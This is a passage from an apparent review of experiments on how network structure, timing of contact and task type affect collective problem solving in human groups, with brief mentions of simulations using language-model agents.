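Brackbill (2017), in *The Network Structure Of Collective Innovation*, noted that earlier experiments had given mixed results and relied on simplified games, played by undergraduates or people recruited through an online marketplace for small jobs. Brackbill and Centola (2020), in *Impact of network structure on collective learning*, instead recruited 180 people with training in statistics and gave them a statistical problem to work on in 16 competitions.

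The competitions formed eight pairs. Groups had ten members in seven of the pairs and 20 in the last. One group in each pair worked in a fully connected network and the other in a ring where everyone could see the two nearest people on each side. The average path length was 1 in the fully connected networks, 1.67 in the ten-member rings and 2.89 in the 20-member ring. Both groups in a pair had the same problem and the same set of random starting solutions. To keep the amount of information equal, members of the fully connected group saw only the top four solutions among all their contacts.

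The task was to choose which variables to include in a model that predicts an outcome, such as a company's weekly sales. With 14 variables, there are 2^14 = 16,384 possible models. Brackbill and Centola scored the models with the Bayesian information criterion:

BIC = k ln(n) − 2 ln(L)

Here k is the number of coefficients in the model, n is the number of observations, and L measures how well the model fits the data. A lower score is better. With 1,000 observations, an extra variable adds ln(1000), or about 6.9, to the score, so it is worth including only if it improves the fit enough to offset this.

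To create false peaks, the researchers mixed each variable with the next one in the data. Suppose ice cream sales depend only on temperature, column A contains the sum of temperature and humidity, and column B contains humidity alone. Column B is useless by itself, and adding it first makes the score worse. Once A is in the model, B becomes useful because subtracting it from A leaves the temperature. Someone who tries B before A will reject it and may never try it again.

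The landscapes had between 9 and 16 peaks each, far fewer than the average of about 1,100 on the most rugged NK landscape with 14 choices. People still got stuck on false peaks.

Each competition lasted 15 rounds of one minute. In each round, a participant did one of the following:

1. They added or removed one variable. If the new model was worse than the old one, the system told them so and gave them back the old one.
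2. They copied another person's whole model. The interface offered this option only if somebody they could see had a better model.

Participants could therefore never move to a worse model, which matches Lazer and Friedman's rule. But unlike the simulated agents, they could continue with their own model instead of copying a better one. A leader board and a pop-up message encouraged them to copy, and their pay, up to $10, depended only on their final model.

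Brackbill and Centola measured performance on a scale from 0, the average of the starting solutions, to 1, the best possible model. They scored both the best solution in each group and the average of all members' solutions. The ring finished ahead on both measures in all eight pairs (p = 0.008, the smallest value this test can give with eight pairs). Its best solution was 20% better on average. Four of the eight rings found the best possible model, but none of the fully connected groups did. By the end, on average, 84% of the people in a ring had a better model than anyone in the matching fully connected group.

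The results over time also matched the simulation. After the first round, the average solution was 69% better in the fully connected groups, where 64% of members had copied the best one available. Scores that early may be close to zero, so a large percentage difference can be a small absolute one. In one pair of groups, most people in the ring had overtaken the best person in the fully connected group by the fifth round.

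Differences in people's starting points explain the result. People in the fully connected groups mostly tried changes to similar models, while people in the ring started from different ones. The ring groups therefore found 36% more distinct solutions, even though people in both networks explored equally often. The same happens in Lazer and Friedman's model.

Lack of time did not hold back the fully connected groups. If ten people hold the same model and each tries one of 14 possible changes at random each round, the chance that they all miss a particular change for five rounds is (13/14)^50, or about 2.5%. The group can therefore check almost every change to that model in a third of the competition.

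The results are impressively consistent, but the eight pairs drew on only three data sets, and five pairs used the same sales data with the columns in a different order. All four rings that found the best possible model were working on the sales data. If we treat each data set as one observation, the ring won three out of three, and if the two networks were equally good, one or the other would win all three a quarter of the time. The competitions show convincingly that the ring was better on these problems, but not how common such problems are.

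### Which differences could matter

The table compares the two designs.

| | Mason and Watts | Brackbill and Centola |
|---|---|---|
| Group size | 16 | 10 or 20 |
| Links per person | 3 in every network | 4 in the ring, everyone in the other network |
| Average path length | 2.20 to 3.87 | 1, against 1.67 or 2.89 |
| Landscape | Map with many peaks | 2,048 or 16,384 models with 9 to 16 peaks |
| Possible moves | Any point on the map | One variable, or copying a whole model |
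| Visible information | Points and scores of three neighbours | Models and scores of up to four people |
| After a bad attempt | A low score for that round | Return to the old model |
| Ignoring a better neighbour | Allowed | Allowed, but discouraged |
| Pay | Points from all rounds | Final model |
| Main measure | Average score over all rounds | Best and average solution at the end |
| Rounds | 15 | 15 |
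| Better network | Shorter paths | Longer paths |

The experiments also tested different ranges of networks. The ten-person ring, which counted as inefficient, had shorter paths than the most efficient network in the map game. This is partly because the groups were smaller, but Mason and Watts also never tested a dense network. They rearranged a fixed number of links, while Brackbill and Centola mainly compared networks with few links to networks with many. If groups do best when information spreads at a moderate speed, both results could be correct. The competitions would then have compared a good network with one that was too fast, and the map game would have compared a good network with ones that were too slow. Even the 20-person ring fits this account. Its average path length of 2.89 is within the range tested in the map game, but it was compared only with a fully connected network.

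The penalty for exploring is another likely cause. On the map, a person who made a bad attempt lost points permanently. In the competitions, a bad attempt wasted only the minute it took, and the person still had the old model. A slow network gives people more time to explore, but this helps little if the penalty is so large that they prefer to stay at a mediocre point. They then depend on others to find better points, and news of these takes longer to arrive in a slow network. But a large penalty might also make people in a fast network settle too early, so we cannot be sure which effect is larger.

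The measures alone probably do not explain the conflict. An average over all rounds favors groups that take an early lead, but in the competitions the fully connected groups lost their lead quickly. By the eighth round, 58% of the people in the rings had a better model than anyone in the matching fully connected group. The rings might well have also done better on an average over all 15 rounds.

The number of rounds was the same, so the time horizon matters only relative to how fast information could spread. In a ten-person ring, information could reach everyone in three rounds, leaving plenty of time to use it. In the slowest network in the map task, it took almost four rounds on average to travel between two people, and players lost points with every round of delay.

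People on the map could also jump anywhere, so a false peak could not trap them as it can trap someone who changes one variable at a time. This makes it less important for other members to search elsewhere, as larger steps do on an NK landscape. In Brackbill and Centola's simulations, the results for the two networks did not change qualitatively when agents sometimes moved at random to worse solutions, which is some evidence against this explanation. But people on a map can see where scores are high and choose points nearby, rather than moving at random.

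Both designs let people ignore a better neighbour, so that freedom cannot fully explain the difference, but people may have used it differently. Barkoczi and Galesic argued that either result can occur, depending on the learning rule. The map players preferred solutions that several neighbours shared, and that kind of rule favours efficient networks. In the competitions, the leader board and the pop-up message instead drew attention to the best solution.

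The range of networks and the cost of exploring seem the most likely explanations, because both would push the results in the observed direction even if the two groups of participants thought the same way. Neither experiment varied these features separately. A direct test would add a fully connected network to the map game and pay half of the groups only for their last round.

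## Experiments that vary what is shared and when

In the oil game and the data science competitions, people saw their neighbours' solutions after every round, and the groups differed mainly in who was linked to whom. Several other experiments have instead varied what group members send each other, when they are in contact, and who chooses the links. Some of these changes kept a group's solutions diverse without cutting most of its communication.

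### Sharing facts and sharing conclusions

*Facts and Figuring* (Shore, Bernstein and Lazer, 2015) separately measured two parts of solving a problem, pooling clues and searching for answers that fit them. The study adapted a game from the US Department of Defense in which 16 people try to predict who will carry out a terrorist attack, what the target is, and where and when it will happen. Each person started with two clues and could search a database of 69 to 83 clues by keyword, once a minute for 25 minutes. They could also send clues to their neighbours and look up the answers their neighbours had registered. Players earned money for each minute a correct answer stayed registered, but they did not learn during the game which answers were correct.

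The researchers studied the effect of clustering (links among a person's neighbours). The "caveman" network has four tightly linked groups of four with a few links between them, and the hierarchy arranges four such groups around a centre. The rewired caveman network replaces some links inside the groups with shortcuts across the network, and the ring has no clustering. The analysis covers 352 people in 51 runs. The last three rows of the table are estimates for a group playing its first round on the first set of clues.

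| | Caveman | Hierarchy | Rewired caveman | Ring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Links | 28 | 27 | 29 | 16 |
| Clustering | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Times the group found each clue | 4.0 | 4.1 | 4.2 | 4.8 |
| Different theories registered | 35 | 36 | 41 | 41 |
| Group earnings (cents per minute) | 392 | 366 | 356 | 326 |

Clustered groups duplicated less of their searching but registered about six fewer theories. Suppose that Ann, Ben, Cleo and Dev are all linked to each other. When Ann finds a clue, she sends it to the other three, so none of them needs to look for it or pass it on within the group. The search tool also left out clues a person already had, so their next searches turned up something else. But when Ann registers "the embassy" as the target, the other three can see that too. If Ben copies her answer, Cleo sees two people who agree and has more reason to copy it herself, even if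 Ann was wrong. People in clustered positions copied more answers, and those who copied were more likely to copy wrong ones.

Shore and colleagues somewhat overstate the first effect when they describe it as a gain in the diversity of information. Dividing the estimated number of finds by the number of times each clue turned up gives about 66 different clues in every network, so the clustered groups learned about as many facts as the others but needed fewer searches to find them. The database held at most 83 clues, so no group had many left to discover.

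The caveman groups earned the most, 10% more than the rewired ones and 20% more than the rings. The comparison with the ring is hard to interpret because the ring has far fewer links. The hierarchy was even more clustered than the caveman network, but its earnings did not differ significantly from those of the rewired network. The evidence that clustering improved performance therefore comes mainly from the comparison between the caveman and rewired networks.

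The results suggest that people should share raw facts widely but wait before sharing their theories. A hospital team, for example, could circulate test results immediately but have each doctor write down a diagnosis before the team discusses the case. Shore and colleagues proposed such a rule but did not test it, since everyone in their experiment could see their neighbours' answers. The rule might not have helped on this task, because the groups with the fewest theories earned the most. It could even do harm when a conclusion contains information that the shared facts lack, as in the combustion simulation by Hallgren and colleagues.

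### Taking breaks from contact

Groups can also share complete solutions, but less often. Bernstein and colleagues had groups of three look for the shortest route through 25 cities. Each person drew a new route in each of 17 rounds, with up to 50 seconds per round. In one condition, people saw the other two members' latest routes in every round after the first. In the second, they saw them only in rounds 4, 7, 10, 13 and 16, and in the third, they never saw them.

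| | Constant contact | Contact with breaks | No contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups that found the shortest route | 33.3% | 48.3% | 44.1% |
| Different routes tried per group | 21.4 | 27.5 | 30.5 |
| Rounds in which a person was close to the shortest route | 18.5% | 10.6% | 8.0% |
| Share of those rounds that led to an improvement | 2.9% | 8.9% | 7.1% |

The groups with breaks found the shortest route significantly more often than those in constant contact. They also found it more often than the groups with no contact, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Contact improved the average route. Without contact, the average route's excess length over the shortest route was about 42% greater than with breaks and about 57% greater than with constant contact. The difference between the two conditions with contact was not significant.

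The average stayed high because seeing the others' routes five times was enough for people with poor routes to copy better ones. The best solutions also benefited, because people in the lead could learn from those behind them. For example, the leader's route may be right in the west and wrong in the east, while another member's route is worse overall but right in the east. The leader can keep the western half of their own route and copy the eastern half of the other. When people are in constant contact, the others' routes soon resemble the leader's and contain little worth copying. After two rounds apart, the routes differ again. The largest improvements came in the rounds when people could see each other's routes after a break, even for people who had no better route to copy.

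The last two rows of the table show the same trade-off. A person counted as close to the shortest route if they had 22 or 23 of its 25 legs and nobody in the group had found the whole route yet. People in constant contact were close most often but rarely improved from there. Multiplying the two rows gives the share of all rounds in which somebody was close and improved, which is about 0.5% with constant contact, 0.9% with breaks and 0.6% without contact.

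Lazer and Friedman's agents could not have benefited in this way, because under their copying rule the leading agent could learn nothing from the others. For people, the advantage of breaks depends on being able to use parts of a solution. Bernstein and colleagues expect no advantage on smooth landscapes, or on landscapes so rugged that even very similar solutions have unrelated values.

A second set of trials gave people a button that reloaded their own best route so far. This improved the average route in all three conditions, but people tried between 20% and 29% fewer different routes. The success rates became almost equal, at 39.1% with constant contact, 39.3% with breaks and 38.1% without contact. People who can always return to their best attempt may spend a break making small improvements to it and then have nothing new to show each other. Limited contact can still help when solutions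 are saved, though, since groups connected in a ring won Brackbill and Centola's competitions even though participants got their old model back after a failed change.

The experiment used only groups of three strangers and one schedule of contact, so it does not show how long breaks should be or whether larger groups need longer ones.

### Keeping lines of work apart until they can be combined

In the route problem, a person working alone can in principle find the best solution. Some inventions instead require several earlier, largely unrelated ones, and a group that develops only one of those cannot get any further. Derex and Boyd (2016), in *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*, designed a game with this property. Players mixed three ingredients at a time to make a remedy for a virus. They started with six ingredients, which allow 56 mixtures. The two best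 mixtures each produced a new ingredient, A1 or B1. Mixtures with A1 could lead to A2 and then A3, and those with B1 to B2 and then B3. The next discovery required both A3 and B3.

The participants were 144 students in 24 groups of six, and each student had 72 attempts. In half the groups, everyone saw the other five members' mixtures and scores after every attempt. Each of the other groups consisted of three pairs, and for the first 36 attempts people saw only their partner's results. After that, one member at a time visited another pair for three attempts and then returned to their own pair for three, until everyone had made one visit.

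| Groups that discovered | Fully connected | Pairs with visits |
|---|---|---|
| A3 | 6 of 12 | 11 of 12 |
| B3 | 4 of 12 | 8 of 12 |
| Both A3 and B3 | 0 of 12 | 7 of 12 |

All seven groups that discovered both ingredients then combined them. If the two arrangements were equally good, a difference this large would occur in about one in 200 experiments.

The fully connected groups got stuck because each success made the other line of research less attractive. Suppose one player discovers A1. Remedies that contain it score better than those made from the original ingredients, so the others start using it too. In almost 70% of cases, players adopted a useful new ingredient within two attempts of its discovery. Soon the whole group is looking for A2. To find B1, somebody would have to go back to the original six ingredients and accept lower scores, and players' pay depended on their total score.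 The further the group gets with A, the larger this drop in score would be. On average, the fully connected groups made their best remedy after 35 attempts and did not improve on it in the remaining 37.

Players in the isolated pairs copied successful players just as readily, but each had only one other person to copy, so different pairs could follow different lines, but did not have to. If each pair is equally likely to follow A or B, all three follow the same line in a quarter of groups, or three out of twelve, which is how many failed for this reason. In the other two unsuccessful groups, the pairs started on different lines, but the visits came too early, and the pair that was behind switched to the more advanced line before it had anything to contribute.

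Someone who divides a project among isolated teams can reduce both risks. Assigning each team a different approach keeps them from all choosing the same one. Teams can also wait to meet until each has a result the others can use, instead of on a fixed date.

By design, progress in the game required both lines of work, which limits how far the result applies. Derex and Boyd cited this requirement to explain why Mason and Watts had found that well-connected groups did better on the oil map, where players could jump anywhere. The two conditions in the remedy game also differed in both the amount and timing of contact, so we cannot tell whether a permanently sparse network would have worked as well.

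In the game, skills were also unusually easy to pass on and retain. In real life, a small isolated group may lose a skill when the only person who has it leaves. Derex and Boyd therefore expected a moderate amount of contact to be best outside the laboratory. A later simulation in Derex, Perreault and Boyd's *Divide and conquer* (2018) supports this and agrees with Fang and colleagues' model of semi-isolated subgroups.

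Sparse links, breaks and initial isolation may all help by keeping a group's solutions different for a time while it moves towards agreement. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* argues that many mechanisms help in this way, including people's reluctance to change their minds and errors in communication. If this is right, a company where everyone uses the same chat channel can keep it open and ask its teams to post nothing about their designs for the first two weeks.

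As of 2026, no one seems to have directly replicated the experiment on breaks or the remedy game with new groups of people. The closest evidence is indirect. A 2018 replication project successfully replicated an earlier study by Derex's team, *Experimental evidence for the influence of group size on cultural complexity* (2013), but that study varied group size rather than the links between members. *Collective Innovation in Groups of Large Language Models* (2024) tested artificial agents in a similar game of combining items. Groups that changed their contacts over time did best, but with agents based on GPT-3.5, an older language model, they did so only when the software automatically copied each discovery to neighbours.

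### Letting people choose whom to follow

Almaatouq, Noriega-Campero and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive social networks promote the wisdom of crowds*, let people choose their own links, whereas researchers chose them in all the experiments described so far. Over 20 rounds, groups of 12 estimated the correlation between two quantities from scatter plots. All members of a group were estimating the same correlation, but some had clear plots and others had misleading ones, and nobody knew how good anyone's plot was. After ten rounds, the researchers reshuffled which members got the clear plots.

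In each round, people made a guess alone, saw the guesses of up to three others, and could then revise their own. The first experiment had 719 participants. Some worked alone, some had three fixed neighbours, and some could choose up to three people to follow after seeing how accurate everyone had been. People who chose their contacts made errors 17% smaller than people with fixed neighbours, and the error of their group's average guess was 18% smaller. The reductions were larger, at 36% and 40%, in the last five rounds before the reshuffle and the last five of the experiment, when groups had had time to adapt.

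The fixed and changing networks set the same limit on how many people each member could listen to, but they differed in how many people listened to the best-informed members. In the fixed network, a person with an excellent diagram directly influenced three others. When people could choose whom to follow, all 11 others could follow that person, and nobody had to read more than three guesses. The changing networks became more centralized around accurate members, then slightly less centralized after the reshuffle, while people looked for new members to follow.

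A second experiment, with 702 participants, varied the feedback. The correlation between a member's accuracy and number of followers was 0.62 when people saw everyone's accuracy, 0.3 when they saw only their own, and 0.2 when they saw none. Full feedback reduced individual errors by another 20% compared with feedback on one's own accuracy alone. The full-feedback condition also repeated the condition with changing links from the first experiment, and the results did not differ significantly, so at least the same team has replicated the main finding.

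Even the most accurate people improved after seeing others' guesses, so following the best member cannot be the whole explanation. People tended to move less towards their neighbours' guesses when their own first guess was good, so someone who is usually right can still accept a correction when they are wrong. This also works in a fixed network, which helps explain why people with fixed neighbours did better than people working alone.

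However, guessing a correlation is closer to pooling than to search, because people have evidence of varying quality about one number and there are no false peaks. On a rugged landscape, if everyone follows the member with the best results, the group may converge too early, as the fully connected groups did in the remedy game. Some evidence suggests that centralized networks can also help with search. Shore, Bernstein and Jang (2019), in *The Benefits of Network Centralization for Collective Intelligence in Exploration/Exploitation Problems*, tested seven networks with 1,620 people on tasks that required switching to a very different solution.

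The advantage of self-chosen links also depends on prompt and accurate feedback, which many groups lack. In simulations by Almaatouq and colleagues, the advantage shrank and eventually disappeared as information about others' accuracy became noisier. Networks that changed quickly did better when the quality of people's information changed often, while slower ones became more accurate when it rarely changed.

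### Choosing what to send

A system with access to what every member knows could select messages for each of them. Colas, Perez and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Adaptive Transmission Programs for Collective Innovation*, tested this idea in a simulation of a computer game in which players combine items to make new ones, such as steam from water and fire. Ten simulated players had 150 turns each, and the group's score was the number of different items its members made. A language model repeatedly wrote and improved programs that controlled which players received which discoveries, and when.

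The simple arrangements used for comparison included a random network, fixed pairs, and pairs that visited each other as in the remedy game. Players in these arrangements ended with about 66 to 70 items, little more or less than players who shared nothing. The best program from each of five searches beat the best of these arrangements by 33% on average. Some programs sent items that few players had, while others sent recipes for which the recipient already had one of the ingredients. Several divided the players into specialized groups, and some of these moved from sharing within groups to sharing between them as the game went on.

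To test whether the choice of content mattered, Colas and colleagues replayed the schedules of 100 successful programs. The same players sent the same number of messages to the same recipients at the same times, but the computer picked the contents at random. The average score fell from 88 items to 67. Good timing and good links therefore added little to the score in this game unless the messages were also useful to their recipients.

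The rules of the game probably exaggerate this effect. Players could use an item received from someone else for only one turn and had to make it themselves to keep it, so a badly chosen message was quickly wasted. In the remedy game, however, a pair could learn a recipe in one visit and use it until the end. The programs also needed access to everything that every player knew, which few organizations could arrange. Colas and colleagues have not yet tested the programs with people.

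## Which tasks groups do better than individuals

In the route experiment by Bernstein and colleagues, groups whose members had no contact found the shortest route more often than groups in constant contact. Before choosing a network, we therefore need to know whether people gain anything by working together on the task. That depends on how their contributions combine and on whether the rest of the group can recognize a right answer when one member has it.

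### How contributions combine

In 1972, the psychologist Ivan Steiner classified group tasks by whether a group can divide them into parts and whether the goal is to do as much as possible or to hit a precise target. He also described five ways members' contributions can combine.

| Type of task | What the group's result depends on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | The sum of all contributions | Shovelling snow |
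| Compensatory | The average of members' judgments | Estimating the temperature of a room |
| Disjunctive | One contribution, which the group adopts | Solving a riddle |
| Conjunctive | Every member, so the weakest sets the limit | Climbing a mountain on one rope |
| Discretionary | Whatever combination the members choose | Decorating a shop window |

A search task is disjunctive because the group needs only one excellent solution. Leavitt's symbol problem was closer to conjunctive, since two answers remained possible if even one card was missing.

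A group's performance depends heavily on the type of task, even when the people are the same. Suppose each of four people has a 30% chance of succeeding alone. If all four must succeed, the group's chance is 0.3⁴, or less than 1%. If one success is enough, the chance can be as high as 76%.

Groups often do worse than their members' abilities would allow. Steiner described a group's actual performance as its potential performance minus the losses that come from working together. These can be losses of coordination, as when members interrupt each other or duplicate work, or losses of motivation. Decades earlier, the French engineer Max Ringelmann had found that people pulling on a rope each pulled less hard as more people joined.

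### The same people working separately

A group has more chances to solve a problem than one person does, even if its members never speak. Lorge and Solomon (1955), in *Two Models of Group Behavior in the Solution of Eureka-Type Problems*, turned this into a baseline. If each person solves a problem with probability p, the chance that all n members fail is (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

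P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

To find out what interaction adds, researchers compare a real group with a nominal group, a set of people who work separately. If each of four people has a 30% chance of solving a problem, and they succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one of them solves it is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%. A real group of four that solves the problem half the time does much better than its average member, but falls 26 percentage points short of this baseline, a shortfall Steiner called process loss. The group fails in about a third of the cases where at least one member could have solved the problem. If members make correlated errors, the baseline overstates what the group can do.

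Lorge and Solomon applied the formula to a well-known 1932 experiment by Marjorie Shaw (not Marvin Shaw, who later ran network experiments). Five groups of four and 21 individuals tried three puzzles. Two involved ferrying people across a river under restrictions, and the third was the Tower of Hanoi, in which solvers move a stack of discs without placing a larger disc on a smaller one.

| Puzzle | Individuals who solved it | Predicted share of groups | Groups that solved it |
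|---|---|---|---|
| Jealous husbands and their wives | 3 of 21 | 46% | 3 of 5 |
| Missionaries and cannibals | 0 of 21 | 0% | 3 of 5 |
| Tower of Hanoi | 2 of 21 | 33% | 2 of 5 |

Shaw had suggested that groups did better because their members interacted. On two of the puzzles, however, chance could easily explain the difference between the groups' results and the prediction. The groups did significantly better than predicted only on the missionaries and cannibals puzzle, and the whole comparison is fragile because it is based on five groups.

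The groups did better than predicted on all three puzzles, and Lorge and Solomon offered a simple explanation. A puzzle may have two stages, and a group can solve it if one member can do the first and another the second, even if nobody can do both. Suppose that 15% of people can do both stages, 15% only the first, 15% only the second, and 55% neither. Groups of four would then succeed 61% of the time, instead of 48% if they needed one member who could do everything. This is close to the 60% observed on the puzzle about husbands and wives, although Lorge and Solomon chose the percentages to fit. A group can therefore beat the baseline when its members can do different parts of a problem and combine their work.

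Real groups can also do worse than the baseline. Davis (1961), in *Models for the Classification of Problems and the Prediction of Group Problem-Solving*, gave word puzzles to individuals and to groups of four who could talk freely. On two of the three puzzles, nominal groups did significantly better than the real ones. The solution times on all three puzzles fitted a model in which every member takes an equal share of the group's time, whether or not they contribute to the solution. They did not fit a model in which the more successful members take more than their share. Under the equal-share model, a group of four with only one member on the right track spends three quarters of its time on the others' ideas.

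### When one right answer is enough

To reach the baseline, a group has to adopt the right answer whenever at least one member has it. Psychologists call this pattern "truth wins". Under "truth supported wins", the group adopts the right answer only when at least two members have it. The table shows how often a group of four would succeed under each pattern.

| Chance that one person succeeds | Truth wins | Truth supported wins |
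|---|---|---|
| 10% | 34% | 5% |
| 30% | 76% | 35% |
| 50% | 94% | 69% |

The difference matters most on hard problems. If only one person in ten can find the answer, a group that requires support for an answer before accepting it does worse than its average member, because the others usually outvote or ignore a lone solver.

*Group Problem Solving*, a set of University of Oregon lecture notes, gives "truth supported wins" as the usual pattern on problems with a correct answer. Insight problems, where the answer is obvious once someone proposes it, instead follow the "truth wins" pattern.

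These patterns also affect which networks can spread an answer to everyone. Suppose people accept an answer only after hearing it directly from two others. In a five-person all-channel network, any two members who have the answer can convince everyone else. In the wheel, two people on the rim can convince the hub, but the other two hear it only from the hub and stay unconvinced. No pair can convince everyone in the chain, the Y or the circle either. If one source is enough, the answer can reach everyone in any connected network. A sparse network is therefore a much greater handicap when people need more than one source.

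### What makes an answer demonstrable

Whether truth wins depends largely on demonstrability. As *The more the merrier?* defines it, a problem is highly demonstrable if members who failed to solve it would still be likely to recognize a correct solution proposed by someone else. Patrick Laughlin and Alan Ellis set out four conditions for this in 1986:

1. The members agree on a system for judging answers, such as arithmetic or the rules of a language.
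2. There is enough information to find the answer within that system.
3. Members who cannot solve the problem understand the system well enough to recognize a correct answer.
4. The member who has the answer has the ability, motivation and time to show the others that it is right.

We can test these conditions on four questions. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? What does "enervate" mean? Will unemployment be higher a year from now? Is it wrong to break a promise to a friend in order to help a stranger?

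| | Agreed system | Enough information | Others can recognize the answer | Solver can show it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bat and ball | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "Enervate" | Yes | Only if someone knows the word | Not reliably | Not without a dictionary |
| Unemployment | Partly | Not yet | Not until next year | Not until next year |
| Promise | No | More facts may not settle it | No | No |

Suppose a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents. Someone who knows it costs 5 can point out that a 10-cent ball would mean a $1.10 bat and a total of $1.20, which the others can check in seconds, however sure they were before. But someone who knows that "enervate" means to weaken, not to energize, can only insist on it. A second person's support is then useful evidence, so "truth supported wins", in which a group adopts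 the correct answer when at least two members support it, is a reasonable rule. A dictionary would let that person prove the answer easily, so demonstrability depends on what a group has at hand as well as on the question.

Groups do not always do much better than individuals on problems that have a correct answer. *Belief Bias in Individual and Collective Reasoning* reports two experiments in which people judged whether a conclusion followed logically from two statements. Groups did only modestly better than individuals, and their advantage was much smaller than earlier studies had found on another logic problem. A logical proof of the answer may not help a group whose members cannot follow it.

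### Breaking a code

Laughlin's letters-to-numbers problems meet all four conditions unusually well. The letters A to J stand for the digits 0 to 9 in a random order, and solvers try to work out the code in as few trials as possible. On each trial, they propose a sum in letters, such as A + D, and learn the answer in letters. They then guess what one letter stands for and find out whether they are right.

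A good idea can save many trials. For example, the digits from 0 to 9 add up to 45, so asking for the sum of all ten letters reveals which letters stand for 4 and 5. A member who thinks of this can explain it in one sentence to people who would never have thought of it.

In 2006 Laughlin and colleagues compared individuals with groups of two to five. Pairs did about as well as the better of two individuals. Groups of three, four and five needed fewer trials than the best of the same number of individuals, a much harder standard than the average member. They also used more sophisticated equations. Groups of four and five did no better than groups of three, according to The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society. The larger groups' lead over the best individual must therefore have been smaller, since the best of five people is usually better than the best of three.

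In *When Three Heads Are Better Than Two*, Wiley and Jensen (2006) found much the same on similar puzzles that combine letters and arithmetic. Groups of three did better than pairs, single people, and the best individuals in nominal groups. Three members may be enough for this kind of puzzle, but neither experiment shows that three is the best size for other tasks.

Groups do less well when a right answer is harder to prove. In an experiment in *Collective Versus Individual Induction*, people had to work out a hidden rule from examples. Groups of four proposed correct rules about as often as the second-best of four individuals, but were as good as the best individual at avoiding rules that did not fit the evidence. This is probably because one counterexample is enough to show that a rule is wrong, whereas several rules may fit all the examples so far.

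### Twenty tasks compared

Most experiments comparing groups with individuals use one task, so they cannot show which features of tasks matter. *The Task Space*, a study in *Management Science*, used 20 tasks, each at three levels of complexity. Of its 1,231 participants, 193 worked alone and the others worked in groups of three or six. Groups did better than a randomly chosen member of a nominal group (the same number of people working alone) on 19 of the 20 tasks, but better than its best member on only five. Depending on the conditions, groups ranged from three times worse than the best individual to 60% better.

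The researchers asked online workers to rate tasks on features such as whether others would accept a correct answer once someone explained it, then used the ratings to predict how groups would do. That feature, called demonstrable correctness, was the most useful predictor. Groups had one of their largest advantages in unscrambling words and one of their smallest in moral reasoning. They also tended to do better on tasks they could divide, and worse when people could not be sure a solution would work.

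For example, making words from a set of letters and writing advertisements both require creativity, but groups beat the best individual only at making words. Anyone can check whether a word exists, so members can simply add words to the list, whereas they have to discuss whether an advertisement is any good. However, the two tasks differ in other ways, and the experiment did not vary demonstrability alone. With only 20 tasks, part of the effect could come from a feature that often accompanies demonstrability.

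Whether groups do better also depends on the baseline, because a group can outperform the best individual but produce less than the same number of people working separately. In a task of thinking up categories for food items, groups produced 1.6 times as many ideas as the best individual. But the task is additive, so three people working separately could pool their lists. They would have three times as many ideas as one person if they were equally productive and their ideas did not overlap.

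### Complexity, speed and quality

Almaatouq and colleagues used a room-assignment task to test whether groups gain more as a task becomes more complex. Each student values each room differently, and the aim is to assign students to rooms so that the total value is as high as possible without breaking any rules. The experiment compared 196 groups of three with 234 individuals on five versions of the task, with a limit of ten minutes per version. Group members could chat by text and move different students at the same time.

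The researchers formed nominal groups by drawing sets of three individuals. They compared each real group with a random member of a nominal group, and with the members who had been the highest-scoring, fastest or most efficient in an earlier session. A manager could make the same choices, because they require only past results. Choosing the best person after seeing everyone's answers would set a higher standard.

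The results differed between the three measures:

- **Quality:** Groups scored higher than a random individual but slightly lower than the highest-scoring one, across all levels of complexity.
- **Speed:** On the most complex version, groups were faster than random and high-scoring individuals, and about as fast as the fastest. They had no such advantage on simple versions.
- **Efficiency (score divided by time):** Groups were less efficient than the selected individuals on simple versions, but more efficient than all of them on the most complex one.

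Time affected efficiency much more than quality did. From the simplest to the most complex version, average scores fell only from about 95% to 85% of the maximum, while the average time rose from two minutes to six. Efficiency also doesn't account for the number of people working. Suppose a group of three scores 85 in four minutes and a good individual scores 90 in six. The group scores about 21 points per minute and the individual 15, but the group uses twelve person-minutes, so it scores only about 7 points per person-minute. The group is the better choice if the answer is urgent, and the individual is better if the other two people have something else to do.

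Almaatouq and colleagues recorded every move, so they could see where groups gained and lost time. Groups produced their first solution sooner at every level of complexity. They also reached their best solution sooner than the fastest individuals on the most complex version, but later than them on the simplest. At all levels, groups spent longer trying alternatives after finding their best solution, and longer deciding to submit. Working together thus added a roughly fixed amount of time, while its benefit grew with complexity. The experiment could not establish whether this benefit came from dividing the work, taking turns, or settling for a solution that was good enough.

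Groups tried more solutions than individuals, and more varied ones, but they did not find better solutions than the highest-scoring individuals. About 14% of the time, groups failed to submit the best solution they had found, compared with 6% for those individuals. A button that restores the best solution so far could prevent some of these failures, although in the route experiment such a button also made people explore less.

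*The Task Space* confirmed that on room assignment, the groups' advantage over a randomly chosen individual grew with complexity. But on whack-a-mole, it shrank as the game got harder. Complexity alone is therefore not enough to decide whether to use a group.

The way people work together may matter too. In *Better together?*, Nederhand, Kervers and colleagues (2026) gave room-assignment problems to 85 people, about half of whom worked in groups of three over a video call. On easy problems, groups scored 100% and individuals averaged 94%. On harder ones, groups averaged 90% and individuals again averaged 94%, a difference that just missed statistical significance. This pattern is the opposite of what Almaatouq and colleagues found, but the evidence is weak. There were only seven groups at each difficulty level, and the analysis counted each member as a separate observation even though groups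 worked out their answers together. One member shared a screen for the whole group, so the others probably could not work on different rooms at the same time. If groups do better on complex problems because they divide the work, this arrangement would have removed most of the benefit.

### Right answers without reasons

The code-breaking groups could explain their ideas to each other, but in many networks people see only each other's answers. *Analytical reasoning task reveals limits of social learning in networks* (Rahwan, Krasnoshtan and colleagues, 2014) tested what people learn from seeing those answers. Participants were asked three questions that each have a tempting wrong answer, including the bat-and-ball question. In another, a patch of lily pads doubles in size every day and covers a lake in 48 days, and people have to say when it covered half the lake. The answer is 47 days, but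 many people say 24.

The experiment had five sessions of 20 people. In one session, people worked without contact. In the others, they belonged to a fully connected network, a random network, a network with a few hubs, or a highly clustered network. Everyone answered each question five times, the first time alone. Before each later attempt, people in a network saw their neighbours' previous answers. People earned money for each correct answer, but nobody learned which answers were correct.

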